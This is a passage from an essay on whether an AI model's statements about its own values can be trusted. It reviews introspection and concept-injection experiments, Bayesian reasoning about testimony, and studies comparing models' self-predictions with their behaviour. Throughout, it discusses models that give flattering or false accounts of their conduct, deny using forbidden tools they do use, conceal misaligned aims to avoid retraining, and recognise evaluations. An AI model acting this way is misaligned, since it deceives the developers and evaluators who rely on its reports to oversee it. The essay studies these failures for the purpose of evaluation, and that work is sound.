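Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested a range of Claude models with 50 randomly chosen words. Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the most effective injection strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. When Lindsey injected nothing, the released models did not report a thought in any of 100 trials, so the successes are hard to explain as lucky guesses. The model also could not have learned of the injection by reading its own output, as in the temperature case, because it reported a thought before writing anything about the concept.

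Lindsey tested whether injection simply makes the model say yes more often by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. Yes answers did not increase. Lindsey also tested whether the pattern makes the model more likely to mention bread, so that it claims to have detected a thought as a way of bringing bread up. In this test, the model was told it could name any concept if it detected nothing, and it still detected the injection on 18 percent of 50 trials.

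The ability depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 percent. But only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. Lindsey also warns that the model may have made up the rest of what it said, such as its description of a thought as "overly intense".

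Another of Lindsey's experiments concerned intentions, which are closer to values than the thought of bread is. Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model said it was an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activations from before the reply, the model often said it had meant the word, and in some cases made up a reason why it had been thinking of bread. The model was apparently consulting an earlier internal state to decide what it had intended, as privileged access requires. But it couldn't tell that someone had planted that state, and its explanation was no better than the shoppers' explanations of why they chose their stockings.

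### A year of replications

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large models that anyone can download, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. Counting only coherent answers, Qwen reported an injection on up to 53.9 percent of trials, depending on the layer, and Llama on up to 31.7 percent. Neither model reported an injection on the control trials. But Qwen named the right concept on at most 13.9 percent of trials, and Llama on at most 12.9 percent. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" three-quarters of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common mistake.

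When the models named the wrong concept, they gave common, concrete and pleasant words unrelated to the injected one. If they could tell what had been injected, their mistakes should have resembled it, as "cake" resembles "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd and then guess what it is. When they guess right, it is probably because injecting a concept makes a model more likely to talk about it. Putting the concept word into the model's earlier reply helped it name the concept much more than it helped it notice the injection, which supports this explanation. Lederman and Mahowald compare the models to people in Nisbett and Wilson's account, who may notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up what it was.

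They also asked Qwen control questions. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where the effect looked genuine, injection at the highest strength led Qwen to say 29 percent of the time that it felt as if it had hands, and 16 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts of its own more often than either, so Lederman and Mahowald still think that some of the effect is real.

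Singh and colleagues doubt that the models detect injections specifically, rather than anything unusual. In Lindsey's design, "someone changed my activations" and "something is odd" are true on exactly the same trials. So they added a condition that pushed the model towards a concept through the wording of the prompt, without editing its activations. Four downloadable models often reported an injection in this condition too, even when their instructions explained the difference. The reports respond to something real, but you can't learn from them whether an injection took place.

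They also argue that success would not be enough to show introspection. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some quantity in the network passed a threshold could detect injections reliably without the system representing its own states. This matters for a theory of introspection, but an evaluator could still use a crude internal alarm if it reliably went off when a model was about to deceive someone, even if the model had no thoughts about its own thoughts.

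A model's denial can also be misleading. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vaněk and colleagues (2026) studied a smaller Qwen model that denied any injection when asked. They examined word predictions from the model's intermediate layers and found clear signs that the network had registered the injection, though these signs weakened in the last layers. Telling the model how introspection in AI might work raised its sensitivity from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, with hardly any increase in false alarms. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar suppressed signal in their larger models. Post-training seems to strongly influence which signals a model reports. Lindsey's base models, which had no post-training, did no better than chance. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that models detected injections best when speaking as the trained assistant.

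In *LLM Introspection* (December 4, 2026), Shiller reviews a year of this work after repeating the existing experiments on a wide range of models. He tested how much of the results he could explain without introspection, and how much models' trained habit of denying that they have mental states affects their answers. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other explanations generally undermine the case for introspection. He doesn't consider the question settled, because only the companies that own the most promising models can test them. But he thinks those companies now have to show that their models are different, since similar results in open models can be explained without introspection.

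That seems right, and it makes Lindsey's result hard to assess. His best models named the right concept more reliably than the open models did and passed his controls, but outsiders cannot run the newer controls on them. An evaluator who wants to base first-person authority on privileged access has, at most, evidence of an ability that fails four times out of five under the best conditions anyone found in 2025.

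### From an injected word to a lasting value

If a future model detected every injected concept and always named it correctly, it could report when researchers had injected the pattern for honesty. But a model can represent honesty without being honest, just as a person can think about courage without being brave.

The parameters that give a model its values are always present, but they may have no distinctive effect on its activations until the model faces a choice, such as one between the truth and its own survival. When an evaluator only asks about such a choice, there may be nothing for an inner sense to detect. A better test would be to change a model's disposition to deceive without telling the model, then check whether its self-description also changed.

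A model might still learn about its dispositions by trying them out. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same behaviour. Singh and colleagues accept this as a kind of privileged access, but note that the model may simply be simulating its own processing to see the result. For an evaluator, simulation would be a good source of self-knowledge, but only as good as the imagined situation. A model reading a question about escaping retraining is in a different position from one that believes it can escape.

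Current models seem to be surprisingly poor at describing their lasting traits. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the background instructions that normally tell them. The models named their family, such as Claude, but not their version. They also underestimated their abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on an index of capability, and models barely revised their estimates after a chance to test themselves. These were quick experiments, but they suggest that a model's description of itself depends more on what people wrote about earlier models than on its own record. If that is true of abilities, which a model uses all the time, it may well be true of values.

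Outsiders can also see much more of a model's inner workings than anyone can see of a person's. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. A description that allows accurate rebuilding must contain much of the information in the activations. Applying this method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. People's privileged access to their own minds matters partly because nobody else can look, whereas researchers studying a model may sometimes get a better answer by examining its activations than by asking it.

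### Do report and behaviour share a cause?

Researchers can also look inside a model to judge a report it has already made. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, call a report faithful if it matches what the model does, and grounded if it arises from the process that makes the model do it. A faithful report can be ungrounded if the model's self-description is right only by chance. Šekrst's causation condition similarly requires the reported state to help produce the report, and Atkinson and colleagues tried to measure whether it does.

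They trained models to make choices for fictional characters. One character was Gregor Samsa, who had to choose between washing machines that differed in five respects, including noise and price. Each character had hidden preferences, which the researchers drew at random so that common sense could not reveal them. An option's value to the character was

*U* = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + *p*₅*x*₅,

where each *x* is one attribute of the option, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and each *p* is the weight the character gives to that attribute. In training, the models saw only pairs of options and the right choice. Then, in a separate conversation, the researchers asked for the five weights and compared them with the weights that best explained the model's choices.

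The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to follow the hidden preferences before it could accurately report how it was choosing. Early in training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but its reports had a correlation of about 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its preferences. The smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports never became accurate, and two of these models tended to report the opposite of what they did.

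The researchers removed parts of what the model had learned, layer by layer, and found that the preferences had moved to earlier layers by the time the reports became accurate. Perhaps the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words could then use them. In a 14-billion-parameter model that could not report accurately, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made its reports much better.

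They then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair made nearly the same choices for the same character, but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to the choices and to the reports, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical patterns, was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. To check that the estimates reflected real causes, they switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than the others to recover the same share of their performance.

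This is much closer to what an evaluator needs than concept injection is. The preferences were lasting dispositions that guided choices, and the test worked without anyone reading the reports. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so the test can't establish whether a particular model's report is grounded. Atkinson and colleagues treat high similarity as good evidence that a report is accurate, but they don't treat low similarity as strong evidence that it is inaccurate. The preferences were also simple and belonged to characters, and nobody knows whether the method works for a complicated disposition such as honesty under pressure.

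Another difficulty is that a lie can be grounded in the fact it denies. A burglar who says he was nowhere near the house says so because he was there. Similarly, a model that would deceive its developers might consult that disposition in order to hide it. The models with inaccurate reports in this experiment had no reason to lie, so the results don't show how a model that did would score. A high score would make it less likely that a model was repeating a sentence unrelated to its dispositions, but an evaluator would still have to rule out deceit.

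### Authority without introspection

On Bar-On's account, a model would need a state that its words express directly, as a child's "I want it" expresses a want. It would not need to observe itself. Some of Lindsey's results fit this quite well. When he injected a concept and asked "What are you thinking about?", some models named the concept. He gave this less weight than the main experiment because a mere impulse to say the word could explain it. But Bar-On's account allows a state to produce the words directly, without the model first noticing the state.

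It is much harder to see a model's "I value honesty" as an expression of honesty, since training can produce the sentence without the disposition. We recognize a child's "I want it" as an expression of desire because it replaces reaching and crying, and because she stops asking once she has the toy. To treat the model's sentence the same way, we would have to know that it fits a similar pattern of behaviour, and someone who knew that would already have independent evidence of the model's values.

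Moran's account is more promising because it relies on weighing reasons, which models are good at, even though they may be poor at inspecting themselves. A model asked whether it values honesty could consider how deception affects the people who rely on it, conclude that honesty matters more than avoiding retraining, and answer on that basis. The post *Introspection in LLMs* says that introspection requires a close connection between a state and the representation of it, but allows either one to cause the other. If deliberating could give a model the value it then reports, the report would be true without the model having to detect a value it already had.

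For this to work, the model's conclusion has to govern what it does. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop. When the gambler comes to the table the next day, his resolution looks to him like one more fact about his past, and he can't rely on it to stop him. He knew what he intended when he made it, but his friends would be unwise to lend him money because of it. Ethicists are a less dramatic example. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed professors on eight moral issues and found that ethicists held stricter views on some, including eating meat, but did not behave clearly better than their colleagues on any.

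A model's conclusions may affect its later conduct even less. If it deliberates in the middle of a task, its reasoning is part of the text it works from and can influence what it does next. But when an evaluator asks about honesty in a separate conversation, the model usually carries none of that reasoning into its later work. Its answer and its later work are linked only by the parameters that produce both. That link may not be enough to make them consistent, since the early version of Atkinson and colleagues' largest model chose well in one conversation and misdescribed its preferences in another.

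The same question about honesty can also call for a decision or a prediction. Moran's account gives a speaker authority over the decision. A model that deliberates well may be able to say "I won't deceive you" as a sincere commitment, but the evaluator wants to predict what the model will do when it has a strong reason to break that commitment. People accept one another's commitments as predictions partly because they have seen how often people keep them, and because those who break them lose friends and jobs. Excellent reasoning behind the commitment would show that the model understands why honesty matters, but a model planning to deceive its developers would understand that just as well.

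## What would a track record on values have to show?

In *Of Miracles* (1748), Hume argued that our trust in testimony rests on experience of a "usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses", and concluded that different kinds of report deserve different weight. He allows nearly complete confidence when one kind of report has always matched one kind of fact, and less when the match has been patchy.

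Hume asked whether it would be a greater miracle for the dead to rise or for a witness who claimed to have seen it to be lying or mistaken. An honest AI system would not be a miracle, but an evaluator can similarly ask how surprising it would be for a model to say it values honesty if it did not.

### What a reassurance is worth

Hume weighed evidence by subtracting the contrary cases from the favourable ones, which is too crude to answer that question. The rule that now bears the name of Thomas Bayes, a clergyman of Hume's time, does better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to several philosophers, including Alvin Goldman, who have used Bayesian reasoning to explain how a hearer can acquire positive reasons for believing a speaker. In its odds form, the rule is

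odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.7 gives odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. The likelihood ratio measures the report's strength as evidence:

likelihood ratio = P(report, if it is true) / P(report, if it is false).

A ratio of 1 means the report is no evidence, because the speaker would have been just as likely to make it if it were false.

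In this section, a model is aligned if its values lead it to act as its developers and users legitimately intend, including when nobody is watching, and misaligned if they don't. Suppose an evaluator considers all the evidence except the model's own word and puts the probability that the model is aligned at 0.7. This figure and the ones that follow are illustrative.

Suppose there are 1,000 models like this one, 700 of them aligned and 300 misaligned. If 99 percent of the aligned models and 95 percent of the misaligned ones say they are aligned, the evaluator hears 693 true claims and 285 false ones. The probability that a model making this claim is aligned is then 693/978, or 0.71, barely above the initial 0.70. If only 20 percent of the misaligned models made the claim, there would be 60 false claims, and the probability would rise to 0.92.

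| Report | How often models make it if it is true | How often models make it if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is true, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am aligned", when most misaligned models say so too | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 0.70 → 0.71 |
| "I am aligned", when few misaligned models say so | 99% | 20% | 4.95 | 0.70 → 0.92 |
| "I am misaligned" | 5% | 1% | 5 | 0.30 → 0.68 |

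Making aligned models more forthcoming would not help. Even if all of them gave the reassurance, the ratio in the first row would be only 1/0.95, and the probability would still round to 0.71. The probability depends almost entirely on what share of misaligned models would give the same reassurance.

The last row uses the same models as the first. The 1 percent of aligned models and 5 percent of misaligned models that don't give the reassurance admit to being misaligned instead. That makes 7 false admissions and 15 true ones, so the probability that a model making the admission is misaligned is 15/22, or 0.68. A reassurance is weak evidence of alignment because nearly every model gives it. Admissions are rare, but misaligned models make them five times as often as aligned ones. Motive is one reason to expect an admission to be better evidence than a reassurance. Hume was suspicious of witnesses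 with an interest in what they affirm, and a model that wants to avoid retraining has an interest in reassuring people but not in confessing.

Admissions have their own weaknesses. Only 22 of the 1,000 models make one, so the evaluator usually won't get one. The ratio for admissions would fall to 1 if 5 percent of aligned models confessed too, perhaps because users had talked them into playing a villain or because post-training had rewarded modest answers. A model that hides its aims competently won't confess. And if developers trained all 22 to give the reassurance instead, the ratio for reassurances would also fall to 1.

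### Why general accuracy is not enough

A developer might reply that its model is right about nearly everything people can check. Richard Price, the minister who had Bayes's work published, made a similar argument in answer to Hume in 1767. He argued that if a witness has no wish to deceive and is right nine times in ten, we should give her report a probability of 0.9, however unlikely the event was beforehand.

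A lottery example, which Pierre-Simon Laplace later analysed, shows when Price's argument works. Suppose there are 1,000 tickets, and a witness who misreports one draw in ten says that number 79 has won. If her mistakes are spread evenly over the other numbers, she will hardly ever name 79 by mistake, and the probability that it won is indeed 90 percent. But suppose she has a bet on 79 and names it whenever she misreports. In 1,000 draws, 79 will win about once, and she will announce it falsely about 100 times. The probability that it won is only about 1 percent, although her overall accuracy is still about 90 percent.

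A model may well have a stake in the claim "I value honesty." The evaluator therefore needs to know what the model says about its values when the truth is unwelcome, and a record of accuracy on other subjects doesn't show that.

A long list of true self-reports from aligned models isn't enough either. It supports the 99 percent in the example, but the evaluator also needs the figure for misaligned models. The evaluator can't get both from one model, because at any given time a model is either aligned or not. A track record on values therefore has to include other models, some of them misaligned, and the evaluator has to know which are misaligned without relying on what they say.

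### Checking values without asking the model

Values are hard to check because an evaluator sees only what a model does in particular situations. A test that offers no chance to escape oversight can't show what the model would do if it had one. Even a staged chance to escape may not show what the model would do with a real one if the model can detect that it is being tested.

Researchers can get around part of this problem by creating the facts themselves. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) further trained three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure code. Narrow training like this can make a model harmful in ways unrelated to trivia or code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

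The researchers established the harm without asking the models about themselves. They gave each model 320 prompts designed to provoke abuse, stereotyping or dangerous advice, collected ten replies to each, and had another model score the worst one. Separately, they asked the models whether they were aligned or misaligned, honest or dishonest, and so on. An indirect version asked the model to answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait. On a scale where 1 is fully misaligned, the original models rated themselves 0.04 on average and the harmful ones 0.53.

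This is the right kind of evidence, because it includes misaligned models and a check that doesn't depend on their word. But these models had no obvious reason to hide anything. When asked what they would prefer to do, many openly chose the harmful option. That makes them the wrong models to use when estimating a likelihood ratio for a model that might be concealing its aims.

Researchers could also train models to conceal their aims and see how often those models reveal them. That would be a better comparison, though concealment that researchers teach a model may differ from concealment that arises by accident in ordinary training. Researchers would need examples of accidental concealment to check, and they would not detect a model that hid its aims well enough.

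### From harmless situations to dangerous ones

Even a well-checked record covers only some situations, and the evaluator has to extend it to others. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) describes a method for this called calibration, in which you test a source on matters you already know about and, if it does well, believe it on matters you don't. This is reasonable with ordinary sources, because it would be a coincidence if they stopped being reliable exactly where your knowledge ends.

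Magnus gives an example in which calibration fails. ChatGPT 3.5 could explain a well-known argument in the philosophy of science quite well, but it was often badly wrong about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, which is closely related but obscure. It once attributed the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis.

That model is long out of date, but the point about coincidence is even more important for values. The evaluator's knowledge doesn't cover situations that are too rare or too dangerous to stage, such as a real chance to escape oversight. A misaligned model would have the most to gain from deception in those situations, so it would be no coincidence if its honesty failed there.

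If an evaluator checks 300 of a model's statements about its conduct and finds no errors, the evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1 percent. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives a shortcut for this calculation called the rule of three. If none of *n* patients has a side effect, the upper limit for its probability is 3/*n*. It also warns that finding no harm doesn't prove there is none, and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it.

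The bound applies only to statements from the same population as the 300. If the model had no reason to lie in any of those 300 cases, the evaluator has learned only about cases like them. The 300 statements must also be independent trials, so 300 rewordings of a single question don't count.

Sampling at random from everything the model says about its conduct would not solve this. Suppose one statement in 10,000 concerns a situation where deception would benefit the model. A random sample of 300 then has a 97 percent chance of containing no such statement. To show that the model is wrong about such situations less than 1 percent of the time, the evaluator would need to check roughly 300 statements about those situations.

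Hume describes an Indian prince who had always lived in a warm climate and refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thinks the prince was right to demand strong evidence, but adds in a note that people in a hot country have never seen water in a Russian winter and so can't be sure what happens to it there. Inspecting more rivers in the heat would not have helped the prince. Similarly, an evaluator who has watched a model only when the stakes were low can't be sure how it will behave when they are high.

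The evaluator could raise the stakes step by step and look for a trend, just as the prince could have cooled some water. This would work well if honesty gave way gradually. But Hume also remarks that cooling water stays liquid until it reaches the freezing point, then turns solid at once. If a model similarly stays honest until the reward for deception passes some threshold, a flat trend below that threshold would be misleading.

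### Is a retrained model the same speaker?

Local reductionists want evidence about the particular speaker. This is straightforward with people, because a friend you have known for years is still the same person. Magnus calls chatbots "moving targets" because developers may adjust them between conversations. When a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have publicly ridiculed, it may have improved generally, or its developers may have fixed only that answer.

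Vaugrante and colleagues show that a small amount of further training can make a track record obsolete. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original models averaged 0.07 for harmfulness. After training on the 800 wrong trivia answers, they averaged 0.71. The retrained models had the same design and original training text, but nobody should have relied on the old models' record to predict how the retrained ones would behave.

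The researchers then tried to undo the damage by training the models on correct answers. Harmfulness fell only to 0.43, while the models' ratings of their own misalignment fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the self-ratings recovered much more fully than the conduct did, mainly because the two smaller models remained quite harmful. An evaluator who had seen self-ratings rise along with harmfulness in the first round of training might have trusted them in the second and been too optimistic about the models' conduct.

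When a model is retrained, an evaluator can ask whether the retraining affected whatever made its earlier self-reports accurate. It may not matter much whether the model still counts as the same speaker. When a newspaper is sold, it keeps its name and most of its staff, but its old record is a better guide to its football results than to what it will print about its new owner. Similarly, if developers taught the model a new programming language, probably not much has changed. If they rewarded it for describing itself differently, the old record may be worthless, especially if they did so in response to the evaluator's own findings, because the model may then pass the same tests by having learned the answers.

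A track record on high-stakes conduct is hard to build because the relevant situations are rare. Evidence comes in slowly, and a developer may replace the model before there is enough of it.

### Many copies, few witnesses

The evaluator might hope to make up for weak testimony by collecting more of it. Hume held that the number of witnesses matters, and in 1838 Charles Babbage used this point against him. Babbage argued that enough independent witnesses can establish any event, however improbable, as long as each is at least somewhat more likely to report it if it happened than if it didn't.

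Babbage's argument works because the likelihood ratios of independent witnesses multiply. A reassurance with a ratio of 1.04 is almost worthless by itself, but 30 independent ones would have a combined ratio of about 3.4, and 100 about 62. In the example, 100 reassurances would raise the probability that the model is aligned from 0.70 to 0.99. Asking a model the same question in 100 separate conversations takes little effort, so this looks like an easy way to establish that it is safe.

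Whether asking repeatedly helps depends on what the 95 percent figure means. If each misaligned model gives the reassurance in 95 percent of conversations, asking 100 times helps a lot, because a misaligned model would fail to give the reassurance about five times and an aligned one about once. But if 95 percent of misaligned models always give it and the other 5 percent never do, each model only repeats its first answer, and the ratio stays at 1.04 however often the evaluator asks.

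Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much repeated answers add on a different kind of task. They gave 15 open models 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates, and recorded how many powers of ten each answer was off by. Across the questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. If *ρ* is this correlation, *N* answers are worth only as much as

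*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones, so 30 answers from one model count as about 1.1.

For any given question, the models' answers varied independently around their average, but the average was wrong, and asking again doesn't correct that. Combining 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7 percent, whereas it would have fallen by at least 74 percent if the answers had erred equally in both directions. Letting copies debate made them agree much more closely but left the shared error almost unchanged. These were fairly small models making numerical estimates, so the exact figures may not carry over to self-reports. But copies of a model share the training that shaped how they describe themselves, so they are likely to share any mistake it introduced. An evaluator who asks 30 copies learns quite precisely what the model tends to say, but not whether it is true.

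Using models from different developers helps only somewhat. Errors in different models' answers in this experiment had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 answers were worth about 1.65 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, especially if the models are more accurate. In a small exploratory test on 46 difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that models from OpenAI and Anthropic share some of their confident mistakes.

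Shared errors can also affect the checking, because researchers often use one model to judge another. Vaugrante and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score the harmfulness of models made from GPT-4.1. The judge might overlook the same things as the models it scores, even though this method doesn't rely on a model's word about itself.

### Reliable but unsafe

Suppose an evaluator has dealt with all these problems and has a long, relevant record with hardly any errors. Pritchard argues that a source can be very likely to be right and still not deserve trust. For example, a parachute might open 99 percent of the time, yet come close to failing every time someone pulls the cord. He calls an outcome safe if it could not easily have failed to occur, and he thinks trustworthiness requires both safety and a high success rate.

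Pritchard holds that knowledge also requires safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been wrong. If you believe your lottery ticket has lost only because the odds against it were enormous, you are almost certainly right. But you don't know it has lost, because you would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. You can know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper, since such papers take great care to print the right numbers.

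Pritchard thinks that generative AI is reliable but unsafe. It usually gives true answers, but it sometimes invents facts and sources, and it can misdescribe an image after a change too slight for people to see. When a user points out an invention, the model usually concedes at once. Pritchard takes this as a sign that it was indifferent to the truth, since a liar would be more likely to defend the story. His examples are about the outside world, but self-reports can be just as fragile, as Šekrst found when she varied the wording of her questions about consciousness.

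A reductionist can accept most of this. Pritchard criticizes believing something only because an AI system said so, and he allows that people can gain knowledge from AI if they combine its answers with independent support, which reductionists already require. An evaluator who believes a self-report because of well-designed checks has such support, and that belief may be safe even though a belief based on the model's word alone is not.

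The reductionist can add that evaluators can test for fragility by changing the wording, language or format of a question, or by retraining the model slightly, and then checking whether the model's reports still match its conduct. If a report could easily have been wrong, some of these small changes should make it wrong. A good record would therefore include many situations and many variations on each.

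This reply doesn't cover the lottery, where inspecting the ticket wouldn't show how close it came to winning. The reductionist may say that an evaluator can decide whether to release a model by weighing how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be, without settling what counts as knowledge. Pritchard imagines that someone tears up your ticket without looking up the result, because it has almost certainly lost. You would be appalled, and he thinks this is because the person didn't know that it had lost. It could also be because they risked a fortune when they could easily have checked the result. Either way, an evaluator who can still run a relevant test shouldn't release a model just because the odds look good.

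Safety can't replace the likelihood ratio either. Suppose a developer's methods could not easily have produced a misaligned model, but any model they produced, aligned or not, would say it was aligned. A belief based on the model's statement could not easily be wrong, but that safety would come entirely from the developer's methods. An evaluator who knew about those methods would learn nothing more by asking the model.

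## How well do models' statements about themselves match their behavior?

A local reductionist wants comparisons of a model's statements about itself with its behaviour. Several research groups published such comparisons in 2025 and 2026. Most concern behaviour in particular tasks, such as how often a model changes its answer when a user disagrees. That is only indirect evidence about values, which determine what a model does when its aims conflict. A few studies provide more direct evidence, mainly by training a model to misbehave and then asking it to describe itself.

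### Asking models to forecast themselves

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested models' self-knowledge by measuring how often they did certain things in nine evaluations, then asking them to predict the results. Three evaluations used exam questions to measure how often the model was right, dropped a right answer when the user insisted on another, or picked an answer it believed wrong because that answer earned more points. Two made the model an airline's booking agent and counted how often it broke the airline's rules and how often it passed the customer to a human. The other four measured demographic bias in decisions such as loans, use of a forbidden tool under pressure, lying under pressure, and extreme misconduct such as blackmail.

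The twelve entries came from six labs. Six of the entries were small or medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered twice, with and without reasoning before it answered.

Blandfort and Pawar divided each evaluation into conditions. In the test of giving in to users, for instance, each exam subject was a condition, and a model might give in more often on law than on chemistry. They scored a set of predictions by its correlation with the measured rates,

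*r* = Σ(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)(*bᵢ* − *b̄*) / √(Σ(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)² × Σ(*bᵢ* − *b̄*)²),

where *pᵢ* is the predicted rate in condition *i*, *bᵢ* is the measured rate, and *p̄* and *b̄* are the averages. The result is +1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the behaviour, about 0 if the two are unrelated, and −1 if they move in opposite directions. Correlation ignores the overall level. A model that gives in 10, 20 and 60 percent of the time in three subjects, and predicts 5, 10 and 30 percent, scores a perfect +1 despite halving every figure.

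They compared fifteen prediction methods, which differed in what the predictor knew and whom the question was about. These are the average correlations for the central comparison:

| What the predictor sees | The model, asked about itself | The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
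| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Models given only a description predicted their own behaviour hardly better than chance. Seeing the exact questions helped, but it helped about as much when models were asked about AI agents in general (0.28) as when they were asked about themselves (0.24). That difference could easily be noise, but if models had privileged access to their own tendencies, asking about themselves should have produced better predictions. Models' answers about themselves also fitted other models' behaviour (+0.25) nearly as well as their own (+0.27).

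Self-knowledge may not show up on exam accuracy because models are too alike. They find the same subjects hard, and Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 percent of the reliable variation was specific to the model. On the airline's rules the figure was about 97 percent, so models differed enough for self-knowledge to show up. But models that saw how each episode began still scored only +0.11 at predicting their own rule-breaking. The difficulty of forecasting a long interaction from its opening may be part of the reason.

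Showing models their own measured rates in other conditions raised the correlation to +0.19. But when Blandfort and Pawar gave the same records to a separate model acting as an outside analyst, the correlation reached +0.28. The useful information was in the records, and the model that had produced the behaviour had no advantage in reading them. The best predictor was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which correlated with the target model's behaviour at +0.53. An evaluator who can't test a model directly would therefore do better to look up how similar models behaved than to ask the model.

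Nearly all of this evidence concerns behaviour rather than values. One method addressed values more directly by presenting each choice as a conflict between values that the model had stated. The method's predictions correlated with behaviour at +0.09.

### The flattering bias

Asking a model about itself had one consistent effect, which was to make the answer more favorable. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower, on average, than the rates they gave for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when models could see the exact questions. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they gave higher rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is exploratory. But they had predicted in advance that models' stated rates would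 fall below their measured ones, and this held in all eight evaluations to which they applied the prediction.

In the evaluation with forbidden tools, all twelve entries said they would never use such a tool. This was true in every test condition for three of them, Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning and GPT-5.5 in both settings. Correlation can't capture this accuracy because it can't be calculated for behaviour that never varies. The other nine gave the same answer but did use the tools, and the stated rates in this evaluation were 42 points too low on average. An evaluator who heard only the denials could not have told the three from the nine, so a denial in this test had a likelihood ratio of 1. The three also might not behave as well outside a test, since Blandfort and Pawar could not check whether models recognized the evaluations.

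The wording of the answers suggests that the denials come from models answering as if asked what they are resolved to do. A model asked whether it would do something tends to state a policy, such as "I would not", but the same model estimates a frequency when asked about AI agents in general. In one experiment, Blandfort and Pawar changed only the subject of the question, and the share of answers that were exactly zero fell from 72 to 49 percent. The same difference between a decision and a prediction limited Moran's account of first-person authority.

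Describing the behaviour more explicitly could make the denials firmer. When the question spelled out that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points, a Gemini model's average prediction fell from 75 percent to zero. Blandfort and Pawar also tried a survey technique for embarrassing questions, in which the model says only how many items on a list it would do, so it never has to admit to any particular one, but this didn't help. Asking in slang led one model to give informative answers instead of denials in one evaluation, but it didn't work for the others.

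### Larger models and extra training

Self-reports from the three frontier models were only 0.02 more accurate than those from the smaller models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. Across all twelve entries, models that did better on exam questions tended to give somewhat more accurate self-reports, but with so few models this could be chance. In two of three cases, frontier models predicted better with the exact questions when they reasoned first. They improved in the same way when asked about AI agents in general.

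Blandfort and Pawar then tried to train self-knowledge into four models by fine-tuning each on examples of its own measured behaviour. They tested the tendency to say yes, measured by how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when endorsing it means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". On kinds of question left out of training, the correlation between DeepSeek V4 Flash's predictions and its own tendency rose from −0.17 to about +0.72.

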